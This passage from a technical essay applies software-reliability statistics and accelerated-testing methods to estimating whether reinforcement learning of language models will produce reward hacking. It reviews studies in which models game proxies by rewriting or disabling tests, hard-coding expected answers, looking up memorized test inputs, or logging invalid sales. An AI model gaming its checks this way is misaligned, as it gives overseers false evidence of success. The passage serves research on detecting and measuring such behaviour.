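For an exploit with a constant rate, the Bayes factor from a clean run, in favor of no such exploit, is e raised to the number of flags expected if the exploit exists. In the earlier example, with 0.512 expected flags and 40% power, the factor is 1.67, which raises a 30% prior that there is no such exploit to 42%.

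Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, derive the same update for software that passes a series of tests. They also show why a 95% confidence level isn't a 95% probability. If 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect and 5% of the faulty ones pass the tests, then all 200 perfect programs pass, along with about 490 of the 9,800 faulty ones. A program that passes therefore has only a 29% chance of being perfect.

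Power usually differs between exploits, and the Bayes factor for a set of clean runs depends on the set's average power across them. Suppose that, if the proxy is exploitable, the exploit is equally likely to be a kind that each run reveals half the time or a kind that no run reveals. Ten clean runs would almost rule out the first kind but provide no evidence against the second. The combined Bayes factor is just under 2, so a 30% prior that the proxy is not exploitable rises to 46%. Someone who assumed that each run had 50% power against every exploit would multiply ten factors of 2 and arrive at 99.8%.

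### Predicting a longer run

To predict how long a run will stay clean, one needs a prior for the hazard. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, work this out for a program that has run without failure. Let the hazard be a constant λ, so that the chance of T clean steps is e^(−λT). With a flat prior, which treats every value of λ as equally plausible, the distribution of λ after T clean steps is Te^(−λT). Averaging the chance of t more clean steps over that distribution gives

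∫ e^(−λt) × Te^(−λT) dλ = T / (T + t)

After 400 clean steps, the chance of another 40 clean steps is 91%, the chance of another 400 is 50%, and the chance of another 3,600 is 10%. For a 95% chance of another 400, the run must already have been clean for 7,600 steps.

If the recipe has one constant hazard and ten seeds each run for 400 steps without hacking, the total number of clean steps, T, is 4,000. A new 400-step run then has a 9% chance of hacking, with a 95% upper bound of 26%. The 9% is an average over all plausible hazards, whereas the bound is calculated from a hazard near the top of the plausible range.

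Littlewood and Strigini admit that the flat prior is unrealistic. It also isn't the only way to represent ignorance, as Bertolino and Strigini (1996) point out in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results*. One could instead consider a failure rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 as likely as one between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, which they think is closer to how people reason about software. After 400 clean steps, the predictions differ widely:

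| Prior for the hazard per step | Chance of 400 more clean steps |
|---|---|
| Flat | 50% |
| Equal weight on each power of ten, from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 | 76% |
| Equal weight on each power of ten, from 1 in a million up to 1 | 90% |
| Flat, then updated on 3,600 earlier clean steps | 91% |

The second and third rows differ only in the smallest hazard considered possible, and 400 clean steps can't establish what that minimum is. In the last row, the prediction was already 90% before the run.

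A rising hazard breaks the one-half rule. Under the Weibull model with shape b, a flat prior on (1/η)^b changes the formula to

(T / (T + t))^b

The chance that a clean run stays clean until it is twice as long falls from 50% to 12.5% with b = 3 and rises to 71% with b = 0.5. Extended coding runs suggested a falling hazard, but restarted puzzle runs suggested a rising one, so the evidence on b is mixed. Neither value accounts for a sudden change, such as a model becoming able to write a working exploit at step 500.

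Butler and Finelli note in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that if the chance of failure changes over time, engineers have to estimate it separately for each point in a mission. For the later steps of training, that means observing runs that have reached them.

### The debate over ultra-reliable software

Littlewood and Strigini were responding to requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for civil aircraft. Under the flat prior, a system must run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure before its estimated chance of surviving another billion hours reaches one half.

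A more favourable prior shortens the test, but only if most of the conclusion is already built into it. In one of their examples, a program has run for 1,000 hours without failure, and the assessor wants to conclude that it has an even chance of lasting another million. One prior that gives this result put the chance of lasting a million hours at 45.8% before the test. The other priors they consider are no easier to defend.

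Butler and Finelli at NASA reached a similar conclusion without using priors. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

They also rejected the popular shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two versions should fail together about once in 10 billion hours. But if they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal it. The calculation assumes independence, which no feasible test could confirm.

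Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, look back on two opposing reactions. Some engineers rejected failure probabilities for design faults altogether. Others argued that since nobody could demonstrate the required failure probability, regulators were right to certify aircraft software without it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both, because deciding which practices make accidents rare enough is a question about probabilities. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show. By 2011, cheap computing had made much longer tests feasible, but doubts remained about whether the test equipment and the checks on its results could be trusted.

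Studies of reward hacking seldom need to show such extreme reliability. A 95% chance that the next 400 steps will be clean requires 7,600 clean steps first, which takes a lot of compute but is possible. The later concern about trustworthy checks applies more directly, because a longer run adds little if the detector can't recognize the exploit.

### The worst prior consistent with what an assessor will assert

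Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor state only the beliefs they can defend, rather than a complete prior. The method then finds the prior consistent with those beliefs that gives the worst prediction. In *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) apply it to the case where the assessor states only a probability P that the software has no faults.

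For the invented run, suppose the assessor asserts a 30% chance that the recipe would never start hacking, however long it ran. (This is a stronger claim than a 30% chance that the proxy is unexploitable within 400 steps.) The hazard is constant but otherwise unknown. Strigini and Povyakalo prove that the worst case puts the remaining 70% on a single hazard q. The chance of t more clean steps is then

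[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^(T+t)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)^T]

If q were high, 400 clean steps would nearly rule it out. If q were tiny, the next 400 steps would probably be clean anyway. The worst value lies between these extremes, and when t = T the minimum works out to

2√P / (1 + √P)

If the prior probability of a zero hazard is P = 0.3, then after 400 clean steps the probability that the next 400 are also clean is at least 71%. That minimum occurs when the hazard, if it isn't zero, is about 0.26% per step. A recipe with that hazard stays clean for 400 steps 35% of the time, so the clean run raises the probability of a zero hazard from 30% to 55%. In the
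 remaining 45% of cases, the recipe has a 35% chance of staying clean for the next 400 steps, which adds 16 points and brings the total to 71%.

The table compares this result with two calculations that use a flat prior. The last column keeps the 30% chance of a zero hazard but spreads the remaining 70% evenly over hazards from 0 to 1.

| Further steps | Flat prior only | 30% on zero hazard, worst case for the rest | 30% on zero hazard, flat prior for the rest |
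|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 89% | 99.9% |
| 400 | 50% | 71% | 99.7% |
| 1,200 | 25% | 53% | 99.6% |
| 3,600 | 10% | 40% | 99.5% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 30% | 99.4% |

The flat prior in the last column looks cautious but leaves the assessor almost certain, after a clean run, that the hazard is zero. It sets the average hazard at 50% per step for recipes capable of hacking, and such recipes would almost never get through 400 steps without hacking. The clean run therefore rules out nearly all of them. Using this prior amounts to assuming that the run has a power of 99.75%. Strigini and Povyakalo warn that a pessimistic prior can produce an optimistic conclusion in this way.

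In the worst-case column, the chance of never hacking stays at 30%. The assessor hasn't ruled out hazards too small for any run to reveal, so the run has no guaranteed power against them. The earlier rise from 30% to 90% depended on the assumption of 95% power.

An assessor can also state how likely the failure rate is to fall within certain ranges, without specifying a full prior. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show that this can require many more requests without failure. To be 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 requests, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 requests without failure, while one who states only the probability that prior gives to each of three ranges needs 46,861.

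They also consider a program that fails once and is then repaired. Keeping the whole record and assuming that the repair changed nothing is more cautious than restarting the count. Under that assumption, the uniform prior requires 9,229 requests in total, and the conservative method requires 52,320. By the same reasoning, a developer who patches an exploit and gets one clean run shouldn't treat the proxy as if it had never failed.

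Engineers can also limit how far ahead they need to predict. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests certifying an aircraft type for its first six months with a small fleet, then using the fleet's record to justify the next period. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how Bishop and colleagues later developed this idea into a formal method for autonomous vehicles.

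A developer could similarly extend a training run by 10% at a time. Under the flat prior, each extension has a 91% chance of staying clean, but doubling the run takes about seven extensions, and the chance that they all stay clean is still one half. Staging lets the developer stop soon after hacking starts, if the detector catches it, but doesn't make hacking less likely.

### Where belief in a flawless system comes from

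The results of these calculations depend mostly on the prior probability that the hazard is zero. Raising it from 30% to 90% raises the worst-case chance of 400 more clean steps from 71% to 97%, with no change in the test. If an assessor gives a zero hazard no probability and asserts nothing else about the hazard, that worst-case chance is zero however long the clean record is.

Strigini and Povyakalo give two grounds for believing that a product may be fault-free. The same organization may have used the same process to build similar products that proved fault-free, or its checks may be known to catch nearly all faults. They concede that nobody can know that a past product was perfect, only that it ran for a long time without trouble. They therefore replace the zero failure rate with a very small one, which makes little difference unless the prediction extends very far ahead.

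Evidence from past products accumulates slowly. Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that a method succeeds again at (n + 1)/(n + 2) if it has succeeded on all n previous projects and the assessor began with a flat prior on its success rate. After ten successes, that chance is 92%, but only if the new project resembles the old ones. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit for autonomous vehicles that move to new driving conditions. In its example, 1,000 failure-free scenarios under the old conditions raise confidence from 84% to about 90%, a limit set by the assessor's prior beliefs.

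After one confirmed failure, the probability that the system is flawless is zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this a strength, because engineers do withdraw a supposedly flawless product after a design failure, repair it, and then need a new argument for the repaired version.

Even supporters of this approach use it only for suitable systems. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015), in *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, apply it to software simple enough to be "possibly perfect", and Bertolino and Strigini call a substantial prior belief in defect-free software implausible in many fields. A proxy reward for a language model is a poor candidate, since almost every proxy is hackable by some policy. It is easier to defend a belief that one optimizer won't exploit the proxy within a fixed budget.

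Past experiments offer only a rough starting point for that belief. In the CHERRL experiments, four of the eight planted flaws showed no onset of exploitation by step 400. But the researchers chose those flaws, so half is a poor estimate of how often training fails to exploit an ordinary proxy's flaws.

Developers can justify more confidence in particular parts of the system. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) recommends pairing a vehicle's machine-learned driving system with simpler safety subsystems, which support stronger prior beliefs because engineers can verify them by conventional means. For a coding model, developers could keep the tests on a machine that the model can't write to. Engineers can inspect that barrier directly, so they have good reason to believe that the model won't edit the tests even in a much longer run, though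 it could still hard-code the expected answers.

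## Testing under deliberately stronger optimization

Developers can test a proxy more stringently by optimizing harder than they plan to in the real run. If the proxy has an exploit, the extra optimization should reveal it sooner, so finding none is stronger evidence that none exists. Engineers use the same idea, called accelerated testing, for products that must last for years. The method depends on conditions that training runs often don't meet.

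### How engineers accelerate a test

The makers of a communications satellite may have eight months to test parts that must work for 10 or 15 years. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) distinguishes two kinds of test for such cases. In a quantitative test, engineers raise the temperature, voltage or rate of use, record when units fail, and use those times to estimate how long the product will last in normal use. They usually know in advance how the product fails and how stress affects that failure. In a qualitative test, engineers look for weaknesses by subjecting the product to extreme vibration or temperature swings until something breaks. They then find the cause and decide whether it could also occur in normal use.

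Qualitative tests are a poor basis for predicting lifetimes, and *More Pitfalls of Accelerated Tests* (Meeker and colleagues, 2013) lists using them this way as a pitfall. Escobar and Meeker mention a costly effort to remove a failure that high stress had caused but that would never have occurred in actual use.

Many quantitative tests rely on the scale-accelerated model, which assumes that stress only speeds up the clock. A unit that would last T_use in normal use lasts

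T(x) = T_use / AF(x)

under stress x, where AF is the acceleration factor. For example, a certain washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week, or 14 times the normal rate, its median life is about 10 months.

For heat, engineers commonly use the Arrhenius formula, which describes how temperature affects the speed of a simple chemical reaction:

AF = exp[11,605 × E × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

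E is the activation energy of the reaction in electronvolts, and the temperatures are in kelvin. Suppose E is 0.7 and engineers test a chip at 125 °C (398.15 K) for use at 55 °C (328.15 K). The exponent is 4.35 and the factor is about 78, so 1,000 hours of testing represent almost nine years of use. Analog Devices' *Details of Reliability Calculations* lists a factor of 77 for the same energy and temperatures. But if E were really 0.5, the factor would be 22 and the test would represent only two and a half years of use.

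Escobar and Meeker cite R. A. Evans, who considered factors of 10 reasonable but called much larger ones "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic".

High stress can also cause different kinds of failure from those in normal use. To predict how long light-emitting diodes would last at 20 °C and 20 milliamps, engineers measured how quickly they dimmed at six temperatures and two currents. At the harshest setting, 130 °C and 40 milliamps, a new failure mode appeared. Including those data produced physically impossible estimates of life in normal use, so the engineers dropped that setting and fitted the model to the rest. Escobar and Meeker's first guideline is that an accelerated test must produce the same failure that occurs in the field.

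### Inferring downward and upward

Another of their examples involves an electronic device designed to run at 10 °C. None of 30 units failed at that temperature, but 10 of 100 failed at 40 °C, 9 of 20 at 60 °C and 14 of 15 at 80 °C. Engineers used the failures at high temperatures to estimate reliability at 10 °C. Using the 10 °C results to estimate reliability at 80 °C would have been badly wrong, because 30 units without a failure put an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate at 10 °C, while 93% of units failed at 80 °C.

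A developer who has seen no exploitation in one run often plans a stronger one, which may be longer, sample more rollouts or start from a better model. Inferring that the stronger run will also be clean is like testing a component at 10 °C and concluding that it will work at 80 °C. Engineers instead test under high stress and infer how the component will behave under lower stress.

Suppose, as in the scale-accelerated model, that a stronger optimizer reaches the same exploits four times as fast as a weaker one. Then 400 clean steps under the weaker optimizer represent only 100 under the stronger one, while 400 clean steps under the stronger optimizer represent 1,600 under the weaker one. Ten clean 400-step seeds of the stronger run would therefore put an upper bound of 26% on the chance of hacking within 1,600 steps of the weaker recipe, whatever the shape of the hazard. Ten clean 400-step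 seeds of the weaker recipe gave a bound of 70% at that length with a constant hazard, and almost 100% with a steeply rising one.

The improvement depends on knowing the acceleration factor, which developers can't estimate from clean runs alone. Engineers estimate it from failures at two or more stress levels, or from long experience with the same kind of failure. If developers know only that the factor is at least 1, ten clean stressed runs give the same bound as ten clean runs of the planned recipe, which is 26% at 400 steps.

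A stress test that finds no exploit is evidence that a planned run won't find one only if the test was harsher and the same exploits are reachable in both. Both conditions are hard to check. A test of 100 steps with four times as many rollouts per step draws as many samples as a planned run of 400 steps, but it makes only a quarter as many updates, so an exploit could appear in the test without having time to spread. An exploit can also fail to show up in a stressed run because another one takes over first. For example, if a model quickly learns to rewrite the tests that grade its code, learning to hard-code the answers would earn it no extra reward.

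### More samples

Raising n in best-of-n speeds up the search for exploits that the starting model already produces. Suppose one answer in 1,000 exploits the proxy and outscores every honest answer. Best-of-100 selects such an answer 9.5% of the time, about 95 times the rate at which the model produces one.

But a coding exploit usually ties with the honest solutions. If 0.1% of the model's answers use the exploit, 20% solve the task honestly, and the procedure picks at random among the answers that pass, the exploit's share of the selected answers can't exceed 0.1/20.1, or about 0.5%. The acceleration factor is then at most 5, even with a million samples. Best-of-n is therefore a much stronger test on tasks that the model can't solve.

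Since best-of-n never updates the model, it can't show whether training would make a rare exploit more common or build one up in stages. It also tends to select outputs that the scorer overrates. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that in robot-control models, larger n increasingly favoured candidates with overestimated scores. Some of these overestimates may be isolated errors that training wouldn't reinforce.

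Deng and colleagues found that sampling more rollouts per task during training could make exploitation start earlier. Because the model, the tasks and the reward all stay the same, this way of strengthening optimization is the least likely to make new kinds of exploit reachable.

Testing a product by running it more often can mislead, because the number of cycles to failure may depend on how fast the cycles come. Engineers call this reciprocity breakdown. For example, a toaster has to cool between uses, and some photocopier parts last for more copies when the machine prints faster. In training, four times as many rollouts per step cut the average wait for a 1-in-100,000 exploit from 390 steps to 98, but each step still makes only one update. If the exploit then takes 60 steps to spread in either case, onset moves from step 450 to step 158, an acceleration factor of 2.9 rather than 4.

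### Faster and looser updates

A higher learning rate makes an exploit grow faster but doesn't shorten the wait for its first appearance, unless other learning is already making the exploit more likely. Within limits, raising the rate speeds up training without much changing its course. In a small model, Moya and colleagues compared step-by-step training with a continuous version. Quantities such as the share of hacks among accepted answers differed between the two by only around 0.01 at a learning rate of 0.4, and by less at lower rates.

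The learning rate can determine whether training increases or reduces hacking. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 64 multiplication problems. The checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer for each problem. In one version all 64 problems shared a wrong answer, and in another each problem had its own. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

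With a shared wrong answer, 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 raised that figure by 3 percentage points on average, which is within the margin of error. A rate of 0.003 raised it by 60 points. With separate wrong answers, training reduced hacking in all ten seeds at rates up to 0.003. At 0.01, it increased hacking in all ten, and the model's accuracy fell to 27.5%.

The model uses the same parameters for every problem, so a wrong answer becomes more likely on other problems when one problem accepts it and less likely when one rejects it. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the model, the difference between shared and separate wrong answers almost disappeared. A developer who tested separate wrong answers only at a rate of 0.01 would have found hacking that slower training suppresses, much like the diode failures at 130 °C.

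Developers can also weaken the penalty on KL divergence, which lets the policy move further from the starting model. KL is a poor way to compare pressure between optimizers, but here the optimizer stays the same. The optimal policy under a KL-penalized objective multiplies the probability of all equally rewarded answers to a problem by the same factor, so exploits keep the share of accepted answers they had in the starting model. Weakening the penalty therefore makes the test harsher only if the penalty was keeping training from raising that share.

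In the experiment with separate wrong answers, training without a penalty lowered the rate of hacking. A strong penalty, with a weight of 0.3, kept hacking at its starting level and reduced accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. Someone who planned to train with that penalty and removed it as a stress test would have seen less hacking in the test than in the planned run. Li and colleagues used a very small model and planted the wrong answers in its earlier training, so their numbers won't carry over to large language models. But the result refutes the general assumption that a weaker penalty makes a test harsher.

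### A more capable model

A more capable model can carry out exploits that a weaker one can't, so it is a natural choice for a stress test. When Khalifa and colleagues trained models that had already seen a little cheating, two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached peak hacking rates of 80% to 90%, while Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B stayed below 20%. Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked at all, despite its size.

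In tests of finished models, more capable models often hack less. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), exploit rates ranged from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which succeeded on more than 86% of the tasks. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that among Anthropic's reasoning models, hacking fell as capability rose. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), recent Claude models no longer show the hacking that users reported in earlier ones. But developers may have trained these models not to cheat, so low rates in finished models are weak evidence about what further reinforcement learning on a flawed proxy would produce.

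*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large tasks, from writing a parser to building an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, while hidden tests checked the features in combination. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but the stronger models passed more of the hidden ones. The researchers treat the gap between the two pass rates as a measure of reward hacking. Some of the gap certainly comes from hacking, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs. But a program whose features work separately and fail together may just have ordinary bugs, so the stronger models' smaller gap could mostly reflect better engineering.

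Task difficulty also affects how often models hack. *EvilGenie* can't rule out that hacking by better models has moved to harder problems instead of declining. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, researchers made three puzzles harder by allowing fewer guesses, adding disks or shuffling the pieces more, and the hack rate rose with difficulty for most of the five models. *Coding or Cheating?* also found that more models tended to attempt hacks on harder tasks. Developers who switch to a stronger model would therefore need to make the tasks harder too, because the model may solve so many of the original ones honestly that the test becomes weaker.

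### Prompts that ask for exploits

Prompting a model to look for exploits can greatly increase how often it uses them at the start of training, which usually shortens the wait for hacking to become common. EleutherAI turned to such prompts after ordinary reinforcement learning had produced little hacking. The researchers had mostly used Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and had tried different settings, mixes of exploits, and several attempts per problem with feedback. They had also put hints in the problem descriptions, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. In one run, the measure of hacking grew about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the apparent hacks were genuine attempts with bugs that had passed weak tests. Asking for exploits sped up the hacking, but the researchers considered such prompts too unlike real training.

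They then fine-tuned models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. The comparison included OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models.

| Fine-tuned model | Exploits found when asked to look | Exploits found when not asked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | about 35% | under 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | about 35% | about 25% |

Asking the models to find exploits raised Qwen's hacking rate at least sevenfold but GPT-OSS's only 1.4-fold, so a developer who measured the effect on one family would badly misjudge it on the other. The models looked equally prone to hacking when asked, because asking tests whether a model can find an exploit and shows little about whether it would look for one unasked. If neither model had found any exploits even when asked, that would have been fairly good evidence that they wouldn't hack without the request either. The 35% rate alone is poor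 evidence of how either model behaves without the request.

Permission to exploit the reward doesn't always speed up hacking during training. Prime Intellect tested three prompts in the experiments that secretly rewarded the word "silver":

| Prompt | Hacking takes off, 1B model | Hacking takes off, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | step 64 | step 66 |
| "You may optimize for any scoring patterns" | step 51 | not within 100 steps |
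| Told not to write about metals or metallic colours | step 41 | step 53 |

The permissive prompt had an acceleration factor of 1.25 for the smaller model and less than 0.66 for the larger one. The prohibition sped up hacking in both, perhaps because mentioning metals made "silver" more likely despite the "not". Prime Intellect reports only one hacking time for each combination of model and prompt, so some of these differences could be due to the seed. Even so, the 3B result is a warning for stress tests. A team that used only the permissive prompt would have seen no hacking during the run, although the same model exploited the reward without that prompt.

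### Training on exploits first

Developers can also fine-tune a model on examples of cheating before reinforcement learning begins. This raises the starting rate of cheating without leaving an unusual instruction in the prompt. Khalifa and colleagues used fine-tuning sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% showed cheating.

For Llama 3.2 3B, the dose affected how quickly hacking spread, but all three versions reached a rate of about 80%, as the scale-accelerated model predicts. In two Qwen models, hacking levelled off at about 19% and 40% with the 5% dose, but reached between 45% and 52% with the higher doses. The dose changed both how fast and how far hacking spread in these models, so no single acceleration factor can describe its effect.

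Fine-tuning may also change which exploit a model learns. In the main Countdown-Code experiments, the 7-billion-parameter model that disabled the test had seen examples of hacking during fine-tuning, while the 3-billion-parameter model that shifted the target had learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone. Khalifa and colleagues attribute the difference to the examples, but the models also differed in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. EleutherAI found a similar effect for one exploit type, "mock functionality replacement". Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find it only after fine-tuning, even though the training examples didn't include it.

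An exploit that appears only after a model has practised cheating is a real flaw in the proxy, but the planned run may be unable to find it. A clean result is more useful, because if a model doesn't exploit the proxy even after that practice, an otherwise identical model without the practice is less likely to do so. This inference covers only exploits that the practice made easier to find. For example, a model that has learned to rewrite tests may be no better at overfitting to them.

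### Pressure that reduces hacking

More reinforcement learning often means more hacking. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. They used eight test settings, including one where a sales assistant could log invalid sales to meet its quota. The later model in each pair exploited the settings 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the other settings.

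Letting a finished model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested hacked more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced hacking. The two Claude models had their highest hacking rates, or tied their highest, with no reasoning.

The effect of a longer search also depends on the method. Zhao and colleagues let coding agents revise their programs repeatedly. The gap between visible and hidden test results didn't reliably shrink, and the worst tenth of cases often got worse. With OpenAI's Codex agent, exploring several branches gave the best hidden-test results, and keeping the highest-scoring version so far gave the largest gap. With another agent, OpenCode, exploring several branches gave the largest gap.

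In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) describe how the average true reward of the answer selected by best-of-n can change as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They state a theorem that this average changes direction at most once for any bounded true reward, but the theorem needs the further condition that the true reward itself changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. For example, suppose the true reward is 1 for answers whose proxy scores lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others. The average is then 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 45, and 0.63 at n = 1,000. Without that condition, a good result at n = 1,000 doesn't guarantee a good result at n = 45.

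Training for longer can also hide an exploit. In Li and colleagues' analysis, an exploit that works on many problems tends to become more common while the pass rate is low and less common once the pass rate is high enough. A long stress test could therefore produce a final model that doesn't hack, even though the model hacked partway through training. Developers who check only the final model would miss the earlier hacking, and a shorter planned run might stop when hacking is at its peak.

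Developers could check a stress setting before relying on it by running the same planted exploits under the planned and stressed settings, with several seeds of each, and comparing the onsets. If one exploit's median onset falls from step 300 to step 100 under the stressed setting, its acceleration factor is 3. If another's rises from step 200 to step 250, its factor is 0.8, and the stressed run is a weaker test for that exploit than the planned run. The lowest factor is the safest one to use, although an unknown exploit could have a lower one. Moya and colleagues found that two training problems can start with the same pass rate and the same share of hacks, yet differ in whether hacking emerges, because the answers that the checker rejects are different.

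If reward hacking appears in a stressed run, developers can treat the run as a qualitative test, finding out how the exploit works and whether the planned run could reach it. False alarms may cost developers less than they cost engineers, since fixing a hole in a test suite is often cheaper than redesigning a product.

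## Extrapolating from weaker to stronger optimization

Developers who can't do a stronger run can measure the true reward at several lower levels of optimization pressure, fit a curve and extend it. To measure the true reward, they have to score saved checkpoints with a trusted check, because an ordinary training log records only the proxy.

The method comes from Gao and colleagues. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to compare answers, then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy and tracked the gold reward.

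Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and let R be the gain in average gold reward. Two formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a reflects how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and b reflects how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Both depend on the proxy and the method. They changed smoothly with proxy size (b shrank as proxies grew), so the researchers could also predict the peak gold reward for different proxy sizes.

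"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" reports a best-of-n formula that was chosen using data only up to n = 1,000 and then predicted the gold reward well up to n = 60,000. This was a forecast, but it extrapolated less far than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, rose only from 2.4 to 3.2, or about 30%. If a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the gold reward can start to decline at an n larger than any tested.

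The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support. Gao and colleagues chose it after looking at all their data, then checked it by refitting the coefficients to the early part of each curve. They had rejected a version with ln(1 + d) partly because it extrapolated worse, so this check wasn't independent of how they chose the formula. They also warn that the formula probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

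### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at

d = a / (2b)

and the gain is back to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b ln d − b, which gives

d = exp(a/b − 1)

The gain at this peak is b × d, and it returns to zero 2.7 times as far out. Because of the exponential, a small error in b moves the predicted peak a long way. With a = 1, two similar values of b give:

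| | b = 0.20 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold reward at d = 5 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Position of the peak | d = 55 | d = 20 |
| Gain at the peak | 10.9 | 5.0 |
| Gain at d = 55 | 10.9 | 0 |

At d = 5, the curves differ by only about 12%. Suppose the measurements stop there, the developers estimate b as 0.20, and the true value is 0.25. If they train to the predicted peak, they will expect a gain of 10.9 but end up with a model no better than the one they started with.

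The same change in b moves the best-of-n peak less in terms of d, from 2.5 to 2, but this reduces the number of samples at the peak from about 1,400 to about 150.

### Why the curves don't transfer between optimizers

Best-of-n chooses among answers that the starting model already gives, so its KL grows with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning starts each step from the policy the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty for drifting, its KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Because some of that movement is unrelated to the reward, a curve fitted to one method's KL doesn't apply to the other.

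The growth rates also affect how far an extrapolation reaches. If KL grows with the square of the step count, d grows in proportion to the step count, so extending a run from 400 to 800 steps doubles d, compared with an increase of only 30% in the best-of-n test. A drift penalty or a decaying learning rate would slow this growth, so developers should measure d instead of inferring it from the step count.

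The curves differed even when pressure was measured by the proxy score. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between the proxy and gold scores, then reached a higher gold peak. The proxy scores were also harder to predict. Gao and colleagues couldn't find a satisfactory formula for them, and their extrapolations were too low at high KL.

Changing the size of the language model had less effect than one might expect. With the proxy held fixed, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This gives some support for extrapolating from a small model to a larger one, but the comparison covers only two sizes. The researchers add that none of their models was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that are.

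The gold reward doesn't always rise first, either. In some best-of-n experiments by Khalaf and colleagues, it fell as soon as n exceeded one. Their proxies generally did worse with less training data or when the researchers corrupted a quarter of the labels.

### Training directly on preferences

Some methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without building a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether such methods also over-optimize. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, each with seven weights on the KL penalty. The gold reward was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to human-written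 ones.

With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. Runs with loose KL limits often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. Within a model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs tracked the win rate, so neither was useful for predicting the decline.

Model size did matter here. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized almost immediately, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimization with one of the methods. This may not contradict the earlier result on policy size, because in direct alignment the language model is also the reward model, and Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models were more robust.

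Gao's reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, the form that Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well as Gao's reinforcement learning formula. This is a problem for extrapolation, because curves that agree over the measured range can peak in very different places. For example, the reinforcement learning curve with a = 1 and b = 0.20 peaks at d = 55. A quadratic that meets it at d = 1 and d = 5 stays within 8% of it between those points, but peaks at d = 6.7.

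Telling the curves apart would take precise measurements. Rafailov and colleagues used 256 prompts per evaluation, which gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about three percentage points, or 6% of its value. More prompts would help, but measuring at higher d would help more, because the curves separate there.

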